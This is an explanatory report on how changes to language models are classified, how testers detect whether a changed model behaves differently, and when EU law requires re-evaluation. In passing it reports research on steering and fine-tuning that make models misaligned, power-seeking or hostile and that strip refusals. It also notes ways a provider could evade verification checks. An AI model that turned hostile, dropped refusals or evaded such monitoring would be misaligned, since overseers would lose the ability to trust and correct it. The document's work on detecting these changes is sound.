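The three groups work best when a model's weights and behaviour either both change or both stay the same. That is the usual pattern, but either can change without the other.

| | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Lossless compression of the model file | Activation steering |
| Different weights | Reordering hidden units together with their connections | Fine-tuning on insecure code |

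Activation steering adds numbers to a model's activations while it runs, so the same weights produce different probabilities for the same text. A new system prompt is a less clear example because it changes the text the model receives, so it belongs in the same cell only if "behaviour" means the behaviour of the whole product.

### Different weights, same answers

Between its attention steps, a language model passes each token's activations through a feed-forward layer of hidden units. In a simple version, each unit multiplies its input by an incoming weight, changes the result to zero if it is negative, and multiplies that by an outgoing weight. The layer then adds up the units' outputs.

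Suppose a layer has one input and two hidden units. Unit A has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and unit B has weights of 0.5 and −1. If the input is 4, A contributes 3 × 8 = 24 and B contributes −1 × 2 = −2, so the output is 22. If an engineer swaps the two units in the file, moving both weights of each, the layer adds −2 and 24 instead of 24 and −2, and the output is still 22. The output is also unchanged for every other input. Swapping only the incoming weights would give 3 × 2 − 1 × 8 = −2, so each unit's two weights have to move together.

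This works because, as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes, hidden units have no natural order. Even a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network computes the same function in each case.

Attention allows more kinds of change than reordering. One set of weights turns each token into a list of numbers, its value, and another set turns the combined values into the layer's output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that multiplying the value weights by any invertible matrix leaves the output unchanged, provided the output weights undo it. A rotation is one such matrix. For example, a value of (3, 4) with output weights of (2, 1) gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating both by about 53 degrees turns them into (−1.4, 4.8) and (0.4, 2.2), which also give 10.

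The same rotation would fail in the feed-forward layer, because a hidden unit would replace −1.4 with zero, changing the result to 10.56. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that with GELU, a common smooth alternative to replacing negative numbers with zero, the only way to transform the hidden units without changing the layer's output is to reorder them.

Some other harmless changes depend on the particular weights. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a unit that outputs zero for every input in the range being considered. Its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the result, but an input outside that range might activate the unit, and the changed weights could then affect the result.

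These equalities hold only in exact arithmetic, so rounding on a real chip may still change a few tokens where the top choices are nearly tied. Most of the layer's weights would differ in a bit-for-bit comparison. Such a comparison can confirm that two models are the same, but a mismatch doesn't show that they behave differently.

### Steering a model or editing its bias

A common way to steer a model starts with running two sets of contrasting prompts through it, such as truthful and deceptive ones. Subtracting one set's average activations from the other's gives a steering vector. As the model generates text, software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at a chosen layer. Pacchiardi and colleagues list steering as a sampling method.

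Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, show that steering is also equivalent to changing a model's parameters. Many layers multiply their input *h* by weights *W* and add a bias *b*, a list of learned numbers that is the same for every input. Adding a vector *v* at strength *m* gives

$$Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)$$

Suppose *W* is 2, *b* is 1 and *h* is 3, so the layer outputs 7. Steering by 2 raises this to 9. If a developer changes the bias from 1 to 3 and saves the model, the output is also 9, and the two versions match on every input. On the JRC lists, however, steering is a system-level change and editing the bias is a weight change. Pacchiardi and colleagues include BitFit, which trains only the biases, under fine-tuning. The same trained numbers could therefore fall into either group, depending on whether the developer saves them in the model file or has the serving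 software add them.

Steering is equivalent to adding a fixed bias only if the software adds the same vector at the same strength for every token. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes steering across all input tokens as the usual practice. If the software steers only when a request looks harmful, a fixed bias can't reproduce the effect. Some models have no bias at the relevant point, so the developer would have to add one.

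Xu and colleagues also compared steering with weight changes in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. They gradually strengthened steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight edits, and measured how strongly the models preferred answers showing a trait, such as power-seeking, to answers showing its opposite. With all three methods, the preference rose in proportion to the strength at first and then levelled off, while the models became less able to write a coherent, relevant answer. The methods are still not interchangeable, because a steering vector shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, while the shift from a LoRA adapter depends on the input, so an adapter can affect some subjects far more than others.

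Steering can also reproduce side effects of fine-tuning. In the persona experiments, adding activation patterns made a model misaligned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) obtains its steering vectors by running the same prompts through a base model and a fine-tuned copy, then averaging the difference in their activations at each layer.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering is a separate kind of adaptation from prompting and fine-tuning. One of its reasons is that a developer can switch steering off without lasting effects, while fine-tuning is hard to reverse. This is an advantage on a server, which can steer one request and not the next. But being easy to switch off doesn't affect what the model outputs while the steering is on, and a developer who changes a bias can restore the old one almost as easily if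 they have kept it.

### Written prompts, learned prompts and context distillation

Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A written prompt can use only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary. Prompt tuning adds extra embeddings to the input and trains them on examples of a task, so they need not match any token in the vocabulary. Prefix tuning adds trained lists of numbers at layers inside the model. Twenty learned embeddings of 4,096 numbers each contain 81,920 trained numbers, less than a third of the 262,144 in a rank-32 adapter for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

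Pacchiardi and colleagues put both methods under fine-tuning, which they define as modifying some or all of the original model's weights. Neither method changes those weights, and they note this themselves when describing prefix tuning. There is still a good reason to list the methods there, because a learned prompt can pick up unwanted tendencies from its training data and can't be checked by reading it. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, a learned prompt would probably count as part of the model, as a LoRA adapter does. After training, however, it works much like a written prompt, and deleting it restores the original model exactly.

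Context distillation moves the effect of a prompt into the weights. The developer gives the original model a prompt *c* and a user's text *x*, and records the probabilities it assigns to each next token. Training then adjusts the weights *θ* of a copy until it gives similar probabilities from the user's text alone:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

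Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer in French, and a developer trains a copy of the model to do the same without the prompt. If the training worked perfectly, the original with the prompt and the copy without it would give the same answers with the same probabilities, even though adding the prompt is a system-level change and training the copy is a weight change. In practice, training covers only some texts, so the copy might return to English on unusual requests. It might also keep answering in French when an application's own prompt asks for English. A developer building on the original can undo the change by deleting the prompt, but one building on the copy would have to retrain it or find the original weights.

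### Adapters, merged models, memory and routing

A LoRA adapter can stay in a separate file, so one server can apply a different adapter for each customer. Someone who checks only the base file will find it unchanged. Permanently adding the adapter to the base weights changes that file, but the model gives the same answers as it did with the separate adapter, apart from rounding differences. It therefore makes sense to treat an adapter as a weight change whether it is separate or merged, and to record which adapter was active in each test.

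Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained models, often by averaging them. It needs no training data and very little computation, so the cost, compute and data measures that Pacchiardi and colleagues consider would be close to zero, even though the behaviour can change a lot. For example, if an engineer averages the two-unit layer above with its reordered copy, both units get an incoming weight of 1.25 and an outgoing weight of 1. For an input of 4, the merged layer outputs 10, although both parents output 22. Engineers can avoid this by lining up the hidden units before merging, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) considers rotations for the same purpose. A merged model has several parents, so a tester has to decide which of them to compare it with.

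Pacchiardi and colleagues count stored user memory as changed input, whereas a model on a laptop that fine-tunes itself on its owner's habits has changed. The owner may not notice the difference, since either system could learn to keep its answers short. But the owner can read and delete a stored note, while fine-tuning spreads the same preference over many weights. Memory also complicates testing, because an evaluator who opens a new account starts with an empty memory and may never see the behaviour that long-standing users get.

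The three groups describe changes to a single model, so they don't cover a product that sends requests to different models under one name. Suppose a small model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and a large one 90 per cent, and the product sends a random 20 per cent of questions to the small one. The product's accuracy is 86 per cent. Raising the small model's share to 50 per cent lowers accuracy to 80 per cent, although neither model has changed. This is a system-level change to the product, but for a user whose questions now go to the small model, it is a weight change that replaces the entire set of weights.

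### Six dimensions instead of three groups

Afdideh and colleagues record six dimensions for each change: the mechanism, the goal, the data needed, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects, and the type of model. The table gives simplified versions of three of these for the cases above.

| Change | Mechanism | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Adds context | One session, or as long as a saved version stays in use | Input and output only |
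| Learned prompt | Updates parameters | Permanent | Part of the model |
| LoRA adapter | Updates parameters | Permanent | Part of the model, or a removable module |
| Model merging | Combines parameters | Permanent | A new, fused model |
| Activation steering | Alters activations | Temporary | Activations only |
| Maintained memory | Adds context | As long as a saved version stays in use | Input and output only |

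Recording separately whether a change persists is a clear improvement, because it distinguishes a one-off prompt from a saved one. Afdideh and colleagues recommend recording updates to saved prompts and document collections even when nobody counts them as changes to the model.

The scheme also makes vague descriptions more precise. In an invented example, the developers of a medical system write in its change log that they fine-tuned the model on recent hospital data to improve performance and add new clinical guidelines. An auditor can't tell from this whether the base weights changed, or whether the guidelines are in the weights or in a searchable collection. The developers then rewrite the entry to list an adapter trained on hospital data and, separately, an update to the collection of guidelines. The auditor now knows that the base weights should be unchanged, and that the adapter and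 the collection are the parts to examine or roll back.

This precision takes more work than using the three groups, which an engineer can remember without a table. Mechanism alone has nine categories, and persistence has eight. Real products also combine several techniques, each of which needs its own profile. In another example, a hospital's model writes radiology reports using an adapter, a collection of guidelines and a formatting prompt, so the three profiles have 18 entries in all. Afdideh and colleagues warn that the published profiles describe typical uses, so someone documenting a real system has to check each entry against what the developers did. The scheme covers routing between experts inside one model but has no entry for routing between separate models.

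More detail does not resolve the steering problem either. Adding a vector while the model runs and saving it as a bias produce the same outputs, but they would get different entries for mechanism, persistence and scope. Changes with different effects can also get identical profiles, because none of the six dimensions records how much behaviour changed. For example, an adapter trained on secure code and one trained on insecure code could have the same profile even if only one made the model hostile.

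## How can one test whether a changed model still behaves the same?

A tester can give the original model and the changed one the same questions and compare the results. To interpret the comparison, the tester needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed, and how large a difference would matter.

### Testing the unchanged model against itself

A test should start by running the original model several times to measure how much its results vary. If the original scores anywhere from 78.5 to 81 per cent over ten runs, a score of 79 per cent for the changed copy is no evidence that its behaviour differs.

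The repeat runs must include whatever varies in normal use, such as server load. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) imitated a busy server by shuffling their 16 test prompts together with 48 requests from real conversations before each run. They then compared each original model with itself 1,000 times to find the range of results to expect from an unchanged model. Commercial services vary too. When they sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the probabilities for the first token of the reply fluctuated around a steady average.

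### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the original answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the changed copy answers 74 of another 100. The difference is not significant in an ordinary statistical test (*p* = 0.31). But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so the copy could be much worse. Conversely, a very large test can make a difference of 0.2 points statistically significant even if it is too small to matter.

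Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two models behave the same. Before collecting any data, the tester chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference, such as two percentage points. The changed model then passes only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. The tester has to choose the margin in advance because someone who has seen the results can always choose one wide enough for the model to pass.

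If the two models really have the same pass rate, the number of questions that gives an 80 per cent chance of passing is roughly

$$n=\frac{\sigma^2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the margin and *σ*² is the variance of the difference between one answer from each model. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly passing a model to 5 per cent, and the 1.282 gives the 80 per cent chance of passing.

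With a pass rate of 80 per cent, the score for each answer has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the two models answer different questions, these variances add up to 0.32, and a margin of 0.02 requires about 6,850 questions for each model, or 13,700 in all.

A tester needs far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. Most questions then add nothing to the difference in scores, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. If 5 per cent of answers switch between right and wrong, in equal numbers each way, the variance of the difference per question is only 0.05 and the tester needs about 1,070 questions. If 10 per cent switch, the number doubles. Some answers would also switch between two runs of the original model, so comparing the original with itself helps a tester plan how many questions to use.

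These numbers apply if there is no real difference. If the copy is truly one point worse, it is still within the margin, but the tester needs about 3,100 paired questions to have the same chance of showing this.

The margin also has to suit the behaviour. If a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent of requests, the increase is less than two percentage points, but the model now gives harmful answers 15 times as often.

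### Comparing capability profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two measures of behavioural change, one of which compares the capability profiles described earlier. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) recommends building these profiles by having a language model rate how much each question demands of each ability. To test one ability at a given level, it leaves out questions that demand a higher level of any other ability, because a model might fail those for lack of the other ability. A model's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. The paper also suggests calibrating the scale against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3.

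This gives four numbers for the original, *C*ₒ, and four for the altered model, *C*ₐ. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two ways to measure the distance between them:

$$d_1=\sum_{i=1}^{4}|C_{o,i}-C_{a,i}|\qquad d_\infty=\max_i|C_{o,i}-C_{a,i}|$$

The L1 distance adds up the changes in all four abilities, while the maximum distance counts only the largest change. The table shows both distances for two invented copies of a model.

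| Model | Attention and search | Language | Learning and abstraction | Reasoning | L1 distance | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | | |
| Copy A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Copy B | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance because it takes account of every ability and because the distances for successive changes add up. If one update lowered Copy A's abstraction score by 0.5 and a later one raised its reasoning score by 1.5, the L1 distance across both updates would be 2.0, the sum of the two changes. The maximum distance would be only 1.5, the larger of the two. L1 therefore suits a regulator who follows a model through many small updates, although the distances stop adding up if a later update reverses an earlier one.

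L1 is also the same for both copies, although Copy B is slightly worse at everything and Copy A is much better at reasoning. On the scale calibrated against people, a gain of 1.5 levels means Copy A can answer reasoning questions that about 30 times fewer people can answer. An assessor concerned about dangerous capabilities should therefore look at the size and direction of each of the four changes, as well as the total.

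Measurement errors also add up across levels. If each level can vary by 0.2 between tests, the L1 distance between a model and itself can reach 0.8, so any threshold for a new model has to be higher than that. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold, because they regard choosing one as mainly a policy decision.

They prefer comparing profiles to comparing individual answers for several practical reasons. Regulators could reuse tests they already need for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. Profiles also help predict performance on unfamiliar tasks and depend less on which benchmarks the tester chooses. Comparing answers across everything a general-purpose model can do would take too many benchmarks to be practical.

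There are good reasons to measure capability, but the capability profile leaves out propensities, which fine-tuning can change a great deal while capability scores barely change. A tester could measure refusal, deception and flattery rates separately and run an equivalence test on each. The maximum distance may be more useful than L1 for this profile, because a large loss of refusals is serious even if nothing else changes.

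### Comparing individual answers

The second JRC measure is CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It measures how far two models agree on multiple-choice questions beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models will by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions if each is 90 per cent accurate, but on only 50 per cent if each is 50 per cent accurate.

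CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o\in O(x)}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

*D* is the set of questions and *O*(*x*) the options for question *x*. The expected agreement comes from two imaginary, unrelated models that give the right answers the same average probabilities, *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options:

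$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

The score is the observed agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a score of 1 means they agree perfectly. Unlike a count of flips, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

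It can also give a low score to a model compared with itself. Suppose a test has two questions with four options each. On the first question, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the right answer. On the second, it assigns 0.4 to the right answer and 0.2 to each of the others. The observed agreement is 1 on the first question and 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28 on the second, an average of 0.64. The average probability of the right answer is 0.7, so the expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. The score is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

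The score is low because an unsure model would often disagree with itself if it sampled two answers to the same question. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA stays below 1 unless the models are completely certain. They accept this because they want agreement between confident models to count for more. But Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating an altered model as new when its similarity to the original falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the unchanged model in this example would count as new. The threshold must therefore be set relative to the original's score when compared with itself on the same questions.

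Even that does not fully solve the problem, because a changed copy can score higher against the original than the original does against itself. Suppose the copy becomes completely unsure about the second question and gives each option a probability of 0.25. Its observed agreement with the original is 0.625 and its expected agreement is 0.475, so its score is 0.29. A rule that flags only scores below 0.25, the original's score against itself, would miss this change.

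A simpler version of CAPA gives each model's chosen option a probability of 1. A model that always makes the same choices then scores 1 against itself, provided it gets at least one question wrong. However, this version ignores changes in confidence that are too small to change an answer.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring the probabilities of the option labels, such as "A" and "B", and rescaling them to add up to 1. This avoids having to compare answers that are several tokens long, but it can hide a change in propensity. If a copy starts to refuse a question 60 per cent of the time and divides the remaining 40 per cent among the labels in the original proportions, the rescaled probabilities will not change.

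Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to compare different models, and most of the evidence for it comes from such comparisons. They found that models used to mark other models' answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. This finding does not show that a small drop in CAPA between a model and its altered copy has practical consequences.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

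When a tester can see both models' probabilities, a more direct measure is the divergence between their output distributions. For one context, the KL divergence from the original's probabilities *P* to the copy's probabilities *Q* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence between identical distributions is zero, so this measure avoids CAPA's problem with self-comparison. The tester still needs a baseline on real hardware, because rounding can produce small differences between runs of the same model. The tester averages the divergence over many contexts, so the result depends on which contexts they choose.

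Goel and colleagues decided against divergence measures because two accurate models will have a low divergence simply by giving high probabilities to the same right answers. This is a serious problem when comparing pairs of models that differ in accuracy. It matters less when comparing a model with its altered copy, because the tester wants to detect any change, whatever its cause.

The size of the KL divergence between the original and changed models doesn't show how much a change matters. Suppose a model chooses equally between two synonyms, and a change makes it choose one of them 68 per cent of the time. The divergence is about 0.07. Now suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99 per cent of the time and with compliance the other 1 per cent, and a change raises compliance to 10 per cent. The divergence is again about 0.07, although the first change is harmless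 and the second makes compliance ten times as likely.

### When the total stays the same but the answers change

Overall scores can hide changes in individual answers even when the weights stay the same. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, using two diffusion language models with 8 billion parameters. These models start with masked text and fill it in over several steps, predicting all the masked tokens in parallel, instead of writing one token after another.

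The researchers varied the precision, GPU type, batch size and several settings of the diffusion process. When they ran the first model, LLaDA, in FP16, BF16 and 8-bit precision, its accuracy on a set of school science questions had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, but some answers changed. One question asked which trait a boy had most likely inherited (his height). The 8-bit version chose the scar on his cheek, while both 16-bit versions chose his intelligence. All three were wrong, so the different answers did not affect accuracy.

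Fang and colleagues also measure how often a setting's answer differs from the most common one. For a question about the Earth's mantle, they changed how many random samples the model pooled before answering. Six settings gave the answers D, A, B, B, B and B. Two of the six differ from B, so the flip rate by this definition is 33 per cent, even though all six scored zero because the right answer was C.

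Their "sample-level" standard deviation is much less informative. It seems mostly to reflect accuracy, though they present values of 0.3 to 0.5 in most tests as evidence of large hidden variation. For example, LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary language model they tested for comparison, scored 78.24 per cent on one benchmark at every temperature, with a sample-level standard deviation of 0.41. A list of answers that are 78.24 per cent right has that standard deviation even if no answer changes.

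Overall scores sometimes changed too. LLaDA's accuracy on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 4 points across different numbers of pooled samples, and changing the number of diffusion steps moved a programming score by 12.6. The examples show that overall scores can hide changes in individual answers, but not that they always do.

### Testing a model through an API

Users who reach a model through an API usually can't see its weights or all of its probabilities. They can still collect its answers and use a two-sample test to check whether these come from the same distribution as answers from a trusted copy, or from the same service at an earlier date. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this method to language models.

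Their best version compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. It then combines the average similarity within each set of answers with the average similarity between the sets:

$$\text{distance}=\text{similarity}_{PP}+\text{similarity}_{QQ}-2\,\text{similarity}_{PQ}$$

*P* is the trusted source and *Q* is the API. If answers from the same source match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources match in 9, the unscaled distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical sources it would be about zero, because the comparison within each set accounts for random sampling. To judge whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets are at least that far apart.

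Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers to each, up to 50 tokens long. In simulations with five models, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting quantisation or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from full precision. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts were Wikipedia passages, which is more evidence that fine-tuning affects unrelated text.

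Other researchers have found the test less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's chance of detecting quantisation in smaller models stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, about the rate of false alarms. The paper also reports large distances between instances of the same model, which it attributes to different serving software. Detecting such a difference is a false alarm if the tester wants to know whether a company has substituted another model, but it is correct if the question is only whether the output distribution differs. Before relying on the test, a tester with access to the weights could quantise a copy and check whether the test detects the change.

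*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which requires a local copy of the original model. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the API and about 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the API's answer among them. If both sources have the same distribution, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank. Too many high or low ranks across prompts suggest that the distributions differ.

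### Differences between hosts of the same model

The same open-weight model can behave differently depending on which company serves it. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (a particular model on a particular company's service) from nine providers offering four Llama models. They compared each endpoint's outputs with those of the weights Meta had released, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven of the 31 had a detectably different output distribution.

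Chance is unlikely to explain the 11 positive results, because a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce only one or two in 31 tests. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a different language model would have. Some of the other 20 endpoints may also have differed from Meta's weights, because the test misses some changes.

The results don't show whether the answers were worse, or what had been done by the providers. They might have quantised the weights, added a watermark or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. Still, someone who tests a Llama model on one host can't assume the result applies to another. The figures are two years old, and the services may behave differently now.

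### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities for the most likely tokens, which reveal more than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues use these to monitor services cheaply. They send a very short prompt, the letter "x", and ask for one token in reply. After repeating this ten times for each version, they average each token's log probability and calculate

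$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where *n* is the number of different tokens returned and *ā* is the average log probability of a token in each version. Shuffling the results between the versions then shows how large *S* can become by chance.

To measure how sensitive their method is, the team made 58 variants of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps with one example per step, pruned different shares of the weights in others, and added random noise to the remaining variants. They compared their method with Gao and colleagues' test and with repeated runs of 100 algebra questions.

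| Method | Overall detection score | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024, or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

The detection score is the chance that comparing the original with a variant gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantages of log-probability tracking are its low cost and its sensitivity to small changes. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder for every method to detect, probably because it changed the weights much less. After one step, it had changed the smallest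 model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They counted a change only if *S* was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but the rate varied widely between providers, with 2.2 at Fireworks and none at OpenAI.

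No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably superficial, because the tokens had different text but the same probabilities.

The method requires log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of working endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway returned. It can't identify the cause of a change, and it can miss one that affects only later tokens. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and keep the response to it the same.

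### Checking the calculation itself

A provider that cooperates can supply stronger evidence. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) developed *TOPLOC* to check that a provider has run the model it claims. While the model generates text, the provider's server takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer at every 32nd token and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the proof. This is faster than generating the text because the checker can process all the tokens at once.

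The checker can't require an exact match, because a different chip or attention routine changes the rounding. Ong and colleagues compare the 128 largest activations, which rounding affects least. They compare the exponents, which set the numbers' magnitudes, and then the remaining digits. When the same model ran on different hardware and software, at most 28 exponents failed to match, so they set the limit at 38 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model produced at least 125.

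The method also distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit calculations, and it made no errors in these tests. But the researchers chose the limits after seeing how much the results varied in the same experiments, so new hardware or models could produce errors. They found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and they expect slight fine-tuning or minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect. A dishonest provider could generate the text with a smaller model and use the large one only to produce the proof.

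### Detecting a change and judging its importance

Bitwise comparisons, divergence, two-sample tests, log-probability tracking and TOPLOC can all show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. The most sensitive can detect a change that no user would notice, such as a single step of fine-tuning.

To tell whether a change matters, a tester has to measure something people care about, such as the share of the model's programs that work or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. An equivalence test can then show whether that measure has stayed within an acceptable margin. Capability profiles help by showing which abilities have changed and by how much. CAPA is useful for finding questions where the answers differ, but someone still has to read those answers to judge whether the differences matter.

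The two kinds of test work well together. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their cheap method often and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. That investigation could still miss behaviour too rare to appear in a test of its size.

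## When does a changed model have to be evaluated again?

Under EU law, whether a changed model must be evaluated again depends mainly on who made the change, how much computation it took and what the product is for. These factors don't show whether an earlier test result still holds, so testers need a separate way to decide which tests to repeat.

### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. A company that alters someone else's model is a downstream modifier. Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new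 model, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. They treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is that it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

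| What the modifier knows | Threshold, in operations |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that figure |
| Neither, and the original model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Neither, and it is another general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² |

For many large language models, the guidelines give an approximate formula for the compute *C*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

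$$C\approx 6PD$$

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. Both training and fine-tuning compute are proportional to the number of parameters, so a modifier who trains all the weights reaches the threshold at a third of the original training tokens, which is 5 trillion for this model.

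If the modifier could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10²² operations, which fine-tuning on about 79 billion tokens would reach. The fine-tune in the example would still be about 8,000 times too small. But this fallback threshold is 63 times lower than the one based on the model's actual compute, so a modifier planning a very large update has good reason to ask the provider for the figure. Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30 per cent. All operations count equally, so training at lower numerical precision does not reduce the total.

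The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number of operations would let someone modifying a small model use far more data than someone modifying a large one. A side effect of the relative threshold is that a model originally trained on more data can be given more further training before whoever modifies it becomes a provider.

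### When the original provider makes the change

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the provider modifies the model. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model once its main training run has started as part of the same model's lifecycle, including work done on the provider's behalf and changes made after release. It does so because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to distinguish one model from another.

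So the same fine-tune can create a legally new model if a customer does it but not if the original provider does. It can also be unclear who made a change, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

A provider that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk can't rely indefinitely on the model's first evaluation, even though the law still treats it as the same model. The provider must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission suggests combining continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

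### Is a simple threshold good enough?

The main argument for the rule is that it is practical to apply. A modifier can estimate compute from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Measuring a change in capability or risk requires many tests and a decision about how large a difference matters. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy regulatory costs. Those who become providers need to document only their modification and its training data. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and expects the number to grow as developers use more compute for them.

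Compute is also a reasonable basis for imposing some of the duties. Someone who has trained a model on trillions of extra tokens has probably used a lot of other people's text, so it makes sense to require a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor guide to risk, because changes that use a tiny fraction of the original training compute can cause emergent misalignment, remove refusals and bring back unlearned knowledge.

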